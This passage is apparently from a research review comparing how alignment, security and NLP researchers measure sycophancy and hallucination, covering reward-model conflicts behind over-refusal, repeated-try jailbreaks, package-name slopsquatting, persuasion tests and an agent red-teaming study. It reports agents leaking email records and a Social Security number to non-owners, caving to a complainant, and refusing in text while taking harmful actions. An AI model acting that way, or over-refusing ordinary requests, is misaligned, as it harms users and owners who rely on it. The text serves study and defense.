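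The scores are not hallucination rates. Many of the prompts give the model a role or task that calls for deception, so a high score may partly reflect obedience. The researchers also built the intent to mislead into the prompts and did not measure it separately. A useless model that evades every question would get a perfect honesty score because it never lies.

Rewards probably also contribute to ordinary hallucination, because evaluators fail to check some of what models write. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward based only on the final answer can give the same score to a valid argument and a fabricated one. For an earlier Anthropic study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) told raters that lying isn't helpful. Their larger models improved on a test of truthfulness, but the researchers did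 not expect human feedback to be the best way to make models honest.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Bai and colleagues are better known for describing the conflict behind over-refusal. They collected two sets of conversations. In one, crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more helpful of two replies. In the other, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. A reward model trained mainly on either set did much worse than chance on the other, presumably because the more compliant reply to a dangerous request is often the more harmful one. Reward models trained on both sets could learn both preferences, and larger models did this better.

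The early chatbots trained this way were too cautious. Many recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A model can probably score well on every harmful request by replying "I can't answer that", which is much easier to learn than being useful.

Their data collection made this worse. Crowdworkers had marked the more harmful reply, so the data showed the model what to avoid but not what a good answer to a harmful request looks like. Such an answer might explain what is wrong with the request or try to talk the user out of the plan, which the researchers called "hostage negotiation". They partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training, and proposed having crowdworkers choose the best reply in future.

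Anthropic's follow-up, *Constitutional AI* (2022), reports that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The chatbot's refusals were therefore a fairly direct result of the crowdworkers' preferences. After one harmful request, it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation.

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) also finds that training one reward model for both helpfulness and harmlessness creates tension within the model. But reward models trained for harmlessness did better than those trained for helpfulness on the helpfulness tests that penalize replies that look useful but are misleading or imprecise. Harmlessness data may therefore also make a reward model less likely to favor such replies.

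### Changing the reward

The most direct remedy is a better reward signal. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining the judgments of more raters or giving raters help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest more representative raters and a better balance of valid and invalid claims in the data. A better signal could reduce sycophancy substantially. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of 4,096 replies from a model told to be sycophantic, the chosen reply was still sycophantic for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions. With an ideal reward model that always favored the truth, the figure was about 25%.

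A second remedy is to train on the judgments of a language model that grades replies against written principles. *Constitutional AI* aimed for a chatbot that refuses unethical requests but always engages with the user and explains its refusals. Written principles avoid some of the raters' biases but can introduce new ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded a model for avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

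For each value, they then trained two copies of a small Llama model, one with instructions that emphasized the value and one with instructions that emphasized its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies and the second in 36.9%. The gap is small, but it appeared for all 20 values and had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause trouble, and the results for 20 random values went in both directions. Developers would therefore benefit from testing their grading instructions as carefully as their models. The reward also has to reflect good principles, as OpenAI found when it released the GPT-4o update even though its written rules discouraged sycophancy.

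The third remedy is oversight. Wang and colleagues describe monitoring a model during training, applying safeguards while it runs, and later auditing its internal workings. They warn that a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots, so a fixed set of tests gradually becomes less useful. This resembles Cotra's worry that penalties might teach a model to hide its behavior.

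### Inferred causes and missing users

Alignment research often infers a cause from behavior, and can be wrong. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) tested whether preference training explains why models give up correct answers when other models disagree. When three other models argued for the same wrong answer, a small Llama model switched to it on 76% of the questions it could otherwise answer. The researchers then compared tuned models from four families with untuned versions, which had only learned to predict text. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the untuned versions switched to the wrong answer at least as often as the tuned ones.

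That is strong evidence against blaming preference training for this particular failure, but weaker evidence about flattery. In ordinary text, an answer that three speakers endorse is likely to appear again, so a model may repeat it without any tendency to please. The result is also compatible with the work of Shapira and colleagues, since training can amplify a tendency only if the model already has it. But it means that repairing the reward may leave much sycophancy in place.

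The other gap is that most of these studies use invented users. The only real people in them are raters, whose biases distort the reward. A researcher can reduce a model's agreement with false beliefs without learning whether anyone made a better decision. OpenAI acknowledged that before the rollback it had not made people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a primary focus, and called this one of its biggest lessons.

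Alignment researchers can reasonably answer both criticisms. Some of their evidence comes from experiments that change the reward and observe the result, as with the paired Llama models. And knowing how a reply affects people does not by itself change later replies, whereas a better reward can improve every product built on the model. But they still need research on users to decide what to reward, because a user can give a thumbs-up as soon as a reply appears, long before anyone knows whether advice such as to stop taking medication was good.

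## Security research: a weakness an adversary can use

Security researchers assume an adversary who wants the model to fail, looks for failures, repeats whatever works and doesn't report it. By contrast, the raters and users in alignment research want the model to work, even though they may reward the wrong replies.

The best argument for this approach is that an attacker changes how often a failure happens. A benchmark measures how often a model fails on requests a researcher chose, but an attacker chooses different ones. Errors that may do little damage when they occur at random can do a lot once someone learns to predict or provoke them.

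### One failure in a thousand

Security researchers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that a person or program judges to have produced the unwanted behavior. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that this rate needs to be based on a threat model that also defines what counts as success. Researchers using *worst-case reasoning* then ask what the most capable attacker allowed by the threat model could achieve.

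Suppose an email assistant should never send out confidential files but does so for one in every thousand requests for them. An employee who accidentally makes such a request once a week would see the failure about once in 19 years. An attacker loses almost nothing when refused and can keep asking. If each try has a chance *p* of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* = 0.001, that is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%, for 1,000 tries and 95% for 3,000.

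The formula doesn't apply if the assistant always releases the same one file in a thousand and never releases the others. The average failure rate is still 0.1%, but an attacker who wants a particular file gains nothing by asking again. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a related effect with 100 harmful prompts. As they made a model's replies more random, the average success rate of a single try barely changed except at the highest settings, but the rates for individual prompts became much more varied. An average can therefore fail to show how much an attacker gains by trying repeatedly.

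In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeating a request helps an attacker against Llama 2, an open model from 2023. When they made 50 harmful requests once each, they got no unsafe answers. When they made each request 100 times, an automated judge flagged at least one unsafe answer for half of them. If every request had the same chance of succeeding, that chance would be about 0.7% per try, and a test that made each request once would find nothing about 70% of the time. The judge also had 100 chances per request to mislabel a safe answer as unsafe, so the true figure may be lower than half, but a perfect score from trying each request once is still weak evidence of safety.

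### Invented software packages

Programmers use *packages*, bundles of ready-made code that they install by name from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Anyone can upload a package. When a coding assistant recommends a package that doesn't exist, the installation normally fails and the programmer loses a few minutes. But if an attacker has registered the invented name, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs on the programmer's computer. In *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, Nesbitt (2025) traces the attack's popular name, "slopsquatting", to a conversation in April 2025.

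The main study is *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025. In its threat model, the attacker can use the same assistants as everyone else and register packages, but cannot alter the models. The victims install the packages the assistant recommends without checking them.

The researchers had 16 models produce 576,000 code samples and checked the recommended packages against the registries' lists. On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by the commercial models, all from OpenAI, didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for the open models. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

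To see whether the errors were random, the researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced a false name, ten times each. The same false name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts, and it never came back for 39%. An attacker can therefore find many of the names in advance by asking the kinds of questions programmers ask.

Accuracy scores barely reflect how often an assistant repeats the same false package name. Suppose two assistants each recommend one package to each of 1,000 users, and 50 of those packages don't exist. The first assistant invents 50 different names, and the second gives the same false name 50 times. Both have an error rate of 5%, but an attacker who registers one false name can reach one user of the first assistant and 50 users of the second.

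Newer models still invent the same package names repeatedly, and different models invent some of the same names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five models from four companies and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of recommended packages didn't exist. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the others. All five models invented the same 104 names, which make up less than 5% of the distinct false names in the study but, by its counts, about 42% of the false recommendations. The registries' rules block some of these names, but an attacker who registered just one of the others could reach customers of all four companies.

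Smaller models remain much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some of them small and open, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended. Retrieval reduced the share to 11.5%.

There is less evidence of actual attacks. Churilov found that somebody had registered about 1% of the false names within six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the others to reserve the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed as malware. People do seem to install packages with invented names. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes a test in which Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under an invented name and saw 30,000 downloads in three months,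 though automated systems may account for some of them.

Spracklen and colleagues point out that checking each name against the registry, much as NLP researchers check a claim against a source, fails once the attacker has registered the name. A benchmark that used the updated registry would also mark the dangerous recommendation as correct. NLP methods generally take the reference as given, but here the attacker can edit it.

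Fine-tuning on valid recommendations cut one DeepSeek model's rate of false package names from 16.1% to 2.7%, but the share of problems the model solved on a coding test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. *Package Hallucinations* (2025), a later article by the same researchers, recommends controls outside the model, such as having a person approve every new package. Many companies also keep a private collection of vetted packages.

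### From deference to persuasion

In the HCI experiments, sycophancy harmed the person the chatbot agreed with. Security researchers worry that if a model acts for one person but defers to another, the second person could turn it against the first.

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) tests how easily models change their answers when persuaded. Its framework, DuET-PD, first asks a model a multiple-choice question about academic knowledge or safety. If the model answers correctly, a program presents arguments for a wrong answer over three turns, and if not, the program presents arguments for the right one.

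On the knowledge questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 55.9% to 27.3% under misleading arguments. The paper says the model kept a correct answer in only 27.3% of cases, but that figure is a share of all the questions. GPT-4o dropped 51% of its correct answers, which was the best result of the nine models, while Llama 3.1 8B dropped 97%. The seven open models gave in to a bare assertion about as often as to a reasoned argument, which suggests that they were deferring more than weighing the evidence.

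Making a model resist every user doesn't solve the problem, because users are sometimes right. Tan and colleagues trained one version of the small Llama model only to resist misleading arguments, and another to also accept valid corrections.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct answers dropped, knowledge | Correct answers dropped, safety | Wrong answers corrected, knowledge | Wrong answers corrected, safety |
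| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 96.7% | 94.2% | 98.7% | 71.7% |
| Trained only to resist | 6.6% | 0.7% | 14.4% | 1.2% |
| Trained to do both | 73.5% | 14.0% | 89.4% | 70.3% |

A test containing only attacks would favor the version trained only to resist, even though that version had almost stopped accepting corrections on safety questions. The balanced training worked well on safety questions, but the model still dropped most of its correct answers on knowledge questions. Both versions gave better initial answers on safety questions, so the training may help with more than deference. These models are all old, and multiple-choice questions are simpler than real conversations.

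An adversary can do more harm when the model is an *agent*, which can take actions such as sending email or deleting files. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual machines. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, and each had an owner. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers used them and tried to make them misbehave.

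The agents did most of what strangers asked, as long as the request didn't look harmful. One gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of 124 email records, most of them unrelated to that researcher. Another refused a direct request for a Social Security number but revealed it when asked less directly.

In the case closest to sycophancy, an agent had named six researchers in a public post without their consent. One of them complained and rejected each remedy as inadequate. The agent offered to remove that researcher's name, then deleted all the researchers' names from its stored memory, and eventually agreed to leave the server. It refused only to erase its entire memory file. When its owner said the server belonged to the agent, it immediately agreed to stay. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues suspect that training to be helpful and to respond to distress made the agent exploitable, but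 they did not test this.

The study shows that such failures can happen but doesn't measure how often. Some attempts failed because agents refused to forge an email's sender, alter stored messages, or believe a false report that their owner's accounts had been stolen. The software was also at an early stage and often malfunctioned. For worst-case reasoning, though, one success under realistic conditions is enough to show that a weakness exists.

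### Why refusal is a poor boundary

A *security boundary* is a point at which a system enforces a rule whatever an untrusted person tells it. A locked account is a boundary because no argument will unlock it. Training a model to refuse only makes refusal likely, and an attacker has several ways to make it less likely.

An adversary can be persistent, as the Llama 2 experiment showed, and can control what the model sees. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, calls refusal training brittle because it depends on a request's apparent intent. An attacker can disguise their real intent. They can also put instructions in a document or email, which the model reads as text alongside its owner's instructions. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) notes that a model may refuse to write a malicious instruction but still process the same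 instruction from someone else. It concludes that safety training is a useful heuristic but not a boundary.

A model acting as an agent may refuse in writing and still take the harmful action. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) studied seven models and found that 33.6% of the harmful actions they initiated came with a genuine refusal in the same turn. A test that checked only the text would have counted those turns as successful refusals. Training on written refusals reduced harmful actions by 20 to 62 percentage points in three models but did not work reliably in others.

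*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal is the wrong tool for controlling actions. A recipe for a weapon is dangerous wherever it appears, so a model can in principle recognize it. But whether an agent may forward a file depends on who has authority over the file, and if the text of the request does not reveal this, better training cannot supply it.

Security researchers therefore prefer *least privilege*, giving a system only the permissions its task requires. An attacker cannot make an agent delete email if the agent only has permission to read it. *Separation of duties* requires one party to propose a sensitive action and another to approve it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) applies this to agents, but warns that the protection disappears if agents can route approvals through one another. Separate filters can check what enters and leaves the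 model, and limits on use make retrying harder. In the email example, a limit of 20 tries would reduce the attacker's chance from 63% to 2%, unless the attacker opened more accounts.

Combining such measures is called *layered defense*, or defense in depth. If three layers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets through. If the same attacks get past all three layers, one in ten gets through. A second language model may share the first model's weaknesses, so it is a less useful layer than a permission check.

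These measures protect actions better than they protect information. In the blood pressure exchange, the chatbot only writes text, so restricting its permissions would not help. Developers still rely mainly on refusals and filters to block dangerous text, and making these stricter makes the chatbot less useful to ordinary users.

### What worst-case scores leave out

Most chatbot users aren't attackers, so an attack success rate doesn't estimate how often they will get bad advice. A developer who minimized that rate alone could end up with a model like the resist-only Llama. The scores are also hard to compare because they depend on what counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues found that one kind of attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a standard refusal phrase counted, but 2.7% of the time when an automated judge checked whether the reply answered the request.

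This is a good objection to treating attack success rates as general safety scores, and Chouldechova and colleagues largely share it. They accept a comparison only when the rates accurately measure the same thing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends fixing the number of tries in advance and reporting success both per try and over all tries, because repeated tries are often not independent.

Security researchers reply that rates from ordinary use were measured when nobody was exploiting the weakness, and that they can change quickly once somebody does. Spracklen and colleagues estimate that even if assistants invented packages only a fraction of a percent of the time, tens of millions of code completions a day would still produce tens of thousands of false names. An attacker needs only a few that recur, even though an individual programmer might never see one. Developers still have to decide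 which attackers are plausible, and these will differ between a chatbot that explains homework and an agent that can read a company's email.

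## Do the communities measure the same behavior?

Two sycophancy benchmarks ranked Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4o in opposite order. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) counted how often a model changed its answer after the user objected. Of the three chatbots it tested, Gemini was the most sycophantic and GPT-4o the least. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a model went to protect the user's self-image when giving personal advice. Gemini was the least sycophantic of the 11 models it tested, and GPT-4o had one of the highest scores.

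One of the benchmarks could be faulty, or researchers who test answers and researchers who study advice may be using "sycophancy" for different behaviors. In the second case, a company could truthfully report less sycophancy while its chatbot still flattered people.

### How each benchmark scores a reply

SycEval uses questions about mathematics and medicine. A model answers, a second model grades the answer, and the user then disputes it, first with a plain contradiction and later with an appeal to authority, an argument and a citation. Fanous and colleagues did not score refusals or off-topic answers. They call a change from a right answer to a wrong one *regressive* sycophancy and a change from a wrong answer to a right one *progressive* sycophancy. Their main figure of 58.19% combines 14.66% regressive and 43.52% progressive changes, so about three quarters of what they counted as sycophancy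 was a change to the correct answer.

There is an argument for counting those moves, because a model that gives way to a correct user only because the user insists will make errors when the user is wrong. But the progressive rate also counts cases where the model noticed its own mistake, which is desirable, because the changed answer looks the same either way.

Later papers treat these categories differently. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reruns SycEval but counts only the regressive changes. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) objects that SycEval treats justified corrections as giving in. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes progressive sycophancy as agreeing with an incorrect rebuttal, nearly the opposite of the original definition.

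ELEPHANT, which Klem and Peters adapted to compare apps with APIs, is based on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of *face*, the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. A reply can protect face by affirming the user or by avoiding anything that imposes on them. GPT-4o labels each reply on three yes-or-no questions: whether it validates the user's feelings or perspective, whether it is vague where it could give clear guidance, and whether it accepts the user's framing of the situation. A model's score on each question is the share of its replies labeled yes minus the share of human replies labeled yes. For example, the 11 models validated the user in an average of 72% of replies to general requests for advice, compared with 22% for people, so their average score was 50 points.

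A fourth score, for moral sycophancy, is the share of 1,591 conflicts in which the model clears both sides.

In one of the paper's examples, a married 32-year-old woman with a baby asks how to feel more confident about making friends. The human reply suggests a group for mothers. DeepSeek's reply begins by assuring her that her feelings are completely normal, and the paper counts it as sycophantic. SycEval could not score this exchange, because there is no correct answer to abandon. Cheng, Yu and colleagues accept that such reassurance can be helpful, and use the human rate as a practical baseline, not as the ideal.

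### Where the reversal comes from

Gemini's total sycophancy rate on SycEval was 62.47%, but its regressive rate was only 9.25%, the lowest of the three chatbots. It ranked as the most sycophantic because it so often changed a wrong answer to the right one. If only right answers abandoned for wrong ones count, Gemini was the least sycophantic of the three on both benchmarks.

| Model family | SycEval: right answer changed to a wrong one | ELEPHANT: validates Reddit posters at fault, compared with humans | ELEPHANT: clears both sides of a conflict |
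| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 9.25% | −1 point | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 14.40% | +76 points | 40% |
| Claude | 18.31% | +45 points | 15% |

The benchmark results still conflict for ChatGPT and Claude, and their agreement on Gemini is only suggestive because Fanous and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Cheng, Yu and colleagues tested the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. The SycEval rates, like those in the FlipFlop experiment, also depend on how often each model's first answer was correct.

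An earlier version of the work complicates Gemini's low score on ELEPHANT. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) asked eight models for one-word verdicts on 4,000 Reddit posts, half by people the forum had blamed and half by people it had cleared. Gemini cleared 18% of the blamed posters, the best result of the eight models, but it also blamed 47% of the cleared ones. GPT-4o cleared 52% of the blamed posters and blamed only 5% of the cleared ones, so it agreed with the forum slightly more often overall (72% to 68%).

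So part of the difference is how readily each model assigns blame. GPT-4o tends to find people not at fault and Gemini tends to find them at fault, so a score that counts only the times a model wrongly clears someone makes Gemini look better. The two-sided test has the same problem, because a model that blamed everyone would get a perfect score of zero. SycEval's regressive rate likewise favors a model that never changes its answer.

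### Do the scores go together?

Cheng, Yu and colleagues conclude from the reversal that different types of sycophancy are "not straightforwardly correlated". They may be right, but the reversal is poor evidence because much of it comes from how SycEval counts corrections. Their other comparisons mostly use similar rather than identical models. For example, they compare their high score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with another study's low score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

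Their own results allow a better test, because the same 11 models answered both the general advice questions and the Reddit posts by people the forum had condemned. If each score measured a stable tendency, models that scored high on one set should also score high on the other. Correlating the published scores gives 0.85 for vagueness, 0.62 for accepting the user's framing and −0.14 for validation. Qwen, for instance, validated people the least on the general questions but the second most, after GPT-4o, on the Reddit posts.

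That result is surprising for validation, because both sets used the same judge and instructions. Models can therefore rank differently on the same type of sycophancy in two situations, so a low correlation between two benchmarks is weak evidence that they measure different types.

*PARROT* (2025) reports correlations below 0.3 between the four parts of another benchmark, Syco-bench, which cover taking the user's side, mirroring, attribution bias and accepting delusions. The paper suggests that either there are several kinds of sycophancy or the tests have blind spots. Measurement noise could also explain the low correlations, because variation in test scores between runs lowers any correlation between them. For example, if each of two tests correlated only 0.5 with a repeat of itself, an observed correlation of 0.3 between them would correspond to 0.6 between the underlying tendencies (0.3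 divided by the square root of 0.5 × 0.5).

### What researchers call sycophancy

Comparing scores can't show whether researchers meant to measure the same thing. Ye and colleagues reviewed how 70 papers define sycophancy and turn the definition into a test. They sorted the behaviors by whether the model responds to a position the user takes or to the user as a person, and by whether the response is explicit or implicit. The table shows how many papers cover each type. Many papers cover several.

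| | Claims that can be checked | Opinions and values | Abilities and character | Feelings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

Pushback tests belong in the first cell. The congratulation in the blood pressure exchange would go in a different cell, since it praises the user's character and leaves a mistaken inference uncorrected. Only one paper covers implicit deference to a user's abilities, such as lowering the standard for someone's work without telling them. The cells are also rather broad. ELEPHANT's validation score covers both feelings, which Ye and colleagues count as part of the person, and perspectives, which are closer to a position.

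Where a test falls in the table affects what a company can claim. OpenAI reported changing GPT-5 to make it less sycophantic. When giving general advice on ELEPHANT, GPT-5 still validated users 44 percentage points more often than people did. It also accepted the assumptions in about 95% of statements such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", the highest rate among the 11 models. OpenAI's report and the ELEPHANT results can both be correct if the changes mainly affected behavior in other cells of the table.

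An earlier and much shorter review, *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025), identified five ways of measuring sycophancy. Researchers give the model a description of the user, ask "Are you sure?", plant misleading words in a question, pair an image with a false statement about it, or have another model rate the replies. None of the studies it covered measured whether people perceived the replies as sycophantic. Batzner and colleagues argue that researchers who don't measure this should use a more modest name, such as "agreeableness bias".

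They also point out that "Are you sure?" tests are hard to distinguish from ordinary tests of robustness, because a model gets the same score whether it changes its answer to defer to the user or because its answers are unstable. This is a strong objection to the most common kind of test, and it fits Kumarappan and Mujoo's finding that models usually gave up correct answers just as readily without preference training.

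The proposal about naming is less convincing. Rehani and colleagues have since built a scale to measure perceived sycophancy. But if sycophancy had to be perceived, the chatbot that misled the debugging students would mostly not count as sycophantic, because few of them noticed anything.

### What 106 experts agree on

Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 researchers, 47 of whom had written papers in the review. Of all respondents, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI, and 88.7% agreed that preference training is its main cause. They agreed with each other much less when they rated 24 behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic).

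The experts' agreement, measured as *single-rater reliability*, was 0.184. This means that about 18% of the variation in the ratings comes from real differences between the behaviors. The rest comes from chance and from differences between the experts, including how severely each one rates in general. The value would be 1 if all the experts gave each behavior the same rating. At 0.184, one expert's rating of a behavior is little help in predicting another's.

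The average rating across all 106 experts had a reliability of 0.960, compared with 0.184 for a single expert's rating. Ratings become more reliable when averaged because individual differences cancel out. The standard formula for 106 raters gives 106 × 0.184 / (1 + 105 × 0.184) = 0.960, and with ten experts the same level of disagreement would give 0.69. Ye and colleagues treat the gap between 0.960 and 0.184 as evidence that the concept is fragmented, but averaging alone accounts for it. The averages are trustworthy as averages, but only the 0.184 measures how far individual experts agree.

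Even the 0.184 may exaggerate the disagreement. Some of the 24 items describe the opposite of sycophancy, such as correcting a user's error, and Ye and colleagues reversed the ratings of those items before their analyses. If every expert rated dropping a correct answer under pressure +2 and correcting an error −2, they would agree perfectly that the two behaviors are far apart. After the reversal, both behaviors would be rated +2, and the ratings would no longer show that difference. If the reliability figure used the reversed ratings, as the description of the methods implies, it mostly reflects disagreement about degree, and the experts may still distinguish sycophancy from its opposite quite well.

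The average ratings suggest where the boundary of sycophancy is unclear. Experts gave the highest rating to changing a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user pushed back, which SycEval calls regressive. When a behavior concerned the user's position, explicit and implicit versions got almost the same rating (1.13 and 1.20). When it concerned the user as a person, explicit versions such as unwarranted praise averaged 1.15, while implicit ones such as a deferential tone averaged only 0.14. Experts therefore see flattery as sycophantic, but not a tendency to spare someone's feelings. Several of ELEPHANT's scores measure behavior in or near this disputed area.

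### Two kinds of hallucination, or three

Research on hallucination has a similar problem. NLP researchers distinguish faithfulness to a source from truth about the world, and OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rank in opposite orders on the two. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) adds two distinctions: whether the model admits doubt, and whether it can give the right answer when the question is asked differently.

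Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating uncertainty. They also surveyed 24 first authors. Of these, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. An earlier study they cite found that the share of papers that define the term had fallen steadily since 2021, and that 40% of researchers would rather call it "fabrication".

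They define hallucination as a confident incorrect answer. To sort wrong answers, they asked each question again in up to 30 paraphrases that added no hints, varying the instructions and the setting that controls how random the replies are. If any version produced the correct answer, they called the error a *semantic illusion*. The name comes from a puzzle in psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people say "two", although they know it was Noah. If no version produced the correct answer but the model expressed doubt in at least one, they counted the response as uncertainty, not hallucination. If every version produced a confident wrong answer, they called the error a *confabulation*.

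The two kinds of hallucination should need different fixes. If the model can produce the right answer, changing the prompt or settings may be enough. If it can't, someone probably has to supply the missing fact. Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods on short factual questions with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The seven methods that use uncertainty to detect hallucinations corrected an average of about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected and 2% to 4% of the confabulations they detected. Methods that supplied outside knowledge did better on confabulations, at about 20%, but still corrected a smaller share of them than of semantic illusions.

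Kim and colleagues argue that the result isn't circular, even though confabulations are defined as the errors that rephrasing can't fix. They say the correction methods were given only the original question, never the paraphrases or the labels. The gap also appeared for methods that don't rephrase anything.

That answers only part of the objection. The labels still sort questions by difficulty, and almost any method will do better on questions that the model sometimes gets right. For half of the semantic illusions, Gemma answered no more than about 17% of the paraphrases correctly, and for Llama the figure was 13%. Some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses. A model with a 5% chance of guessing right on each try has a 40% chance of getting at least one correct answer in ten independent tries, and a 79% chance in 30. So the two kinds are probably better understood as the ends of a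 scale. But a scale is useful if it predicts which errors are easy to fix. About ten of the 91 papers concluded that a model needed outside knowledge without checking whether different wording or settings would remove the error.

The labels also depend on whether the instructions invite the model to admit that it doesn't know. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the errors were labeled confabulation and 2% uncertainty. Adding an instruction that invited the model to admit ignorance reduced confabulation to 4% and raised uncertainty to 32%. Most of the apparent confabulations therefore came from models that could express doubt but hadn't been invited to. The seven detection methods gave their highest hallucination scores to the uncertain replies, so a method can look effective by flagging answers that already admit doubt.

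Alignment research has a stricter standard for what a model knows than Kim and colleagues do. The MASK benchmark requires a belief to be consistent, while Kim and colleagues take one correct reply among dozens as enough to show that the knowledge is accessible. If a model answered a question correctly one time in seven, their study would count that as knowledge, but under MASK the model would have no belief or a false one. Security researchers also need to distinguish errors that repeat from errors that vary, because an attacker who wants to register an invented package name needs the model to keep producing that name. A confabulation that may be different each time is much less useful to the attacker.

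### Should there be one definition?

The best argument for a single definition is that it can reveal a pattern that separate tests miss. Before ELEPHANT, most tests of sycophancy needed a stated belief and a correct answer. The idea of protecting face explains both why a model might accept a false sum and why it might avoid telling someone that they behaved badly. This idea led Cheng, Yu and colleagues to look for and find behaviors that the older tests could not detect. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose another general account, in which sycophancy is a failure at the boundary between social alignment and epistemic integrity (roughly, between fitting in with the user and being faithful to the evidence).

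A shared definition also makes it harder for a developer to fix only the easiest form of a problem and declare the whole problem solved. Kim and colleagues want researchers to report each type of error separately, but they still keep "hallucination" as the general term.

The case for separate terms is mostly practical. A model's hallucination rate can improve because it expresses doubt more often, makes better use of information it already has, or gains access to a search engine. Developers need to know which of these happened to decide what to do next. A broad definition can also include good behavior. Expressing doubt is sycophantic if it hides a clear answer, but correct if the evidence is unclear. Pulipaka and colleagues argue that tests that count any acknowledgment of feelings as suspect push developers toward models that are accurate but cold.

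Much of this dispute is about whether a definition should group behaviors by their cause or by the harm they do. If preference training produces both flattery and false agreement, a single term for both makes sense for an alignment researcher who wants to change the training. The term may be of little use to an HCI researcher if flattery and false agreement affect people differently, and there is some evidence that they do. According to Ye and colleagues, an experiment by Rathje and colleagues separated validating language from one-sided facts and found that validation mainly made people enjoy the chatbot more, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme.

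SB 1119, a California bill on companion chatbots for children, defines excessive sycophancy by its harm, as behavior likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". This avoids listing the behaviors, but Ye and colleagues note that anyone enforcing such a law would have to know which behaviors cause the impairment.

For now, the case for reporting results separately is stronger. It takes little extra work, and readers can combine separate results later but can't recover them from a single published total. For example, readers can see where Gemini's high score came from only because SycEval reported regressive and progressive changes separately.

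### What would settle it

To find out whether the different tests reflect a common tendency, researchers would have to run all of them on the same versions of the same models, and on many more than 11. With 11 models, an observed correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. They would also have to access the models in the same way. In the study by Klem and Peters, ChatGPT's score for moral sycophancy more than doubled between the API and the app, which is enough to create or hide a disagreement between two benchmarks. Repeating each test would show how much of the remaining disagreement is noise.

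Two recent papers use part of this design. *Don't Blame The Preferences* tests models at successive stages of training with SycEval, ELEPHANT and a test of agreement with users' opinions. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) compares scores on several benchmarks, including ELEPHANT and an "Are you sure?" test, before and after a single intervention in the model. Scores that rise and fall together would be evidence of a shared cause, unless the model is simply getting better or worse at everything. Studies of models' internals have so far found that agreement and praise can be adjusted separately, which is evidence against a single mechanism.

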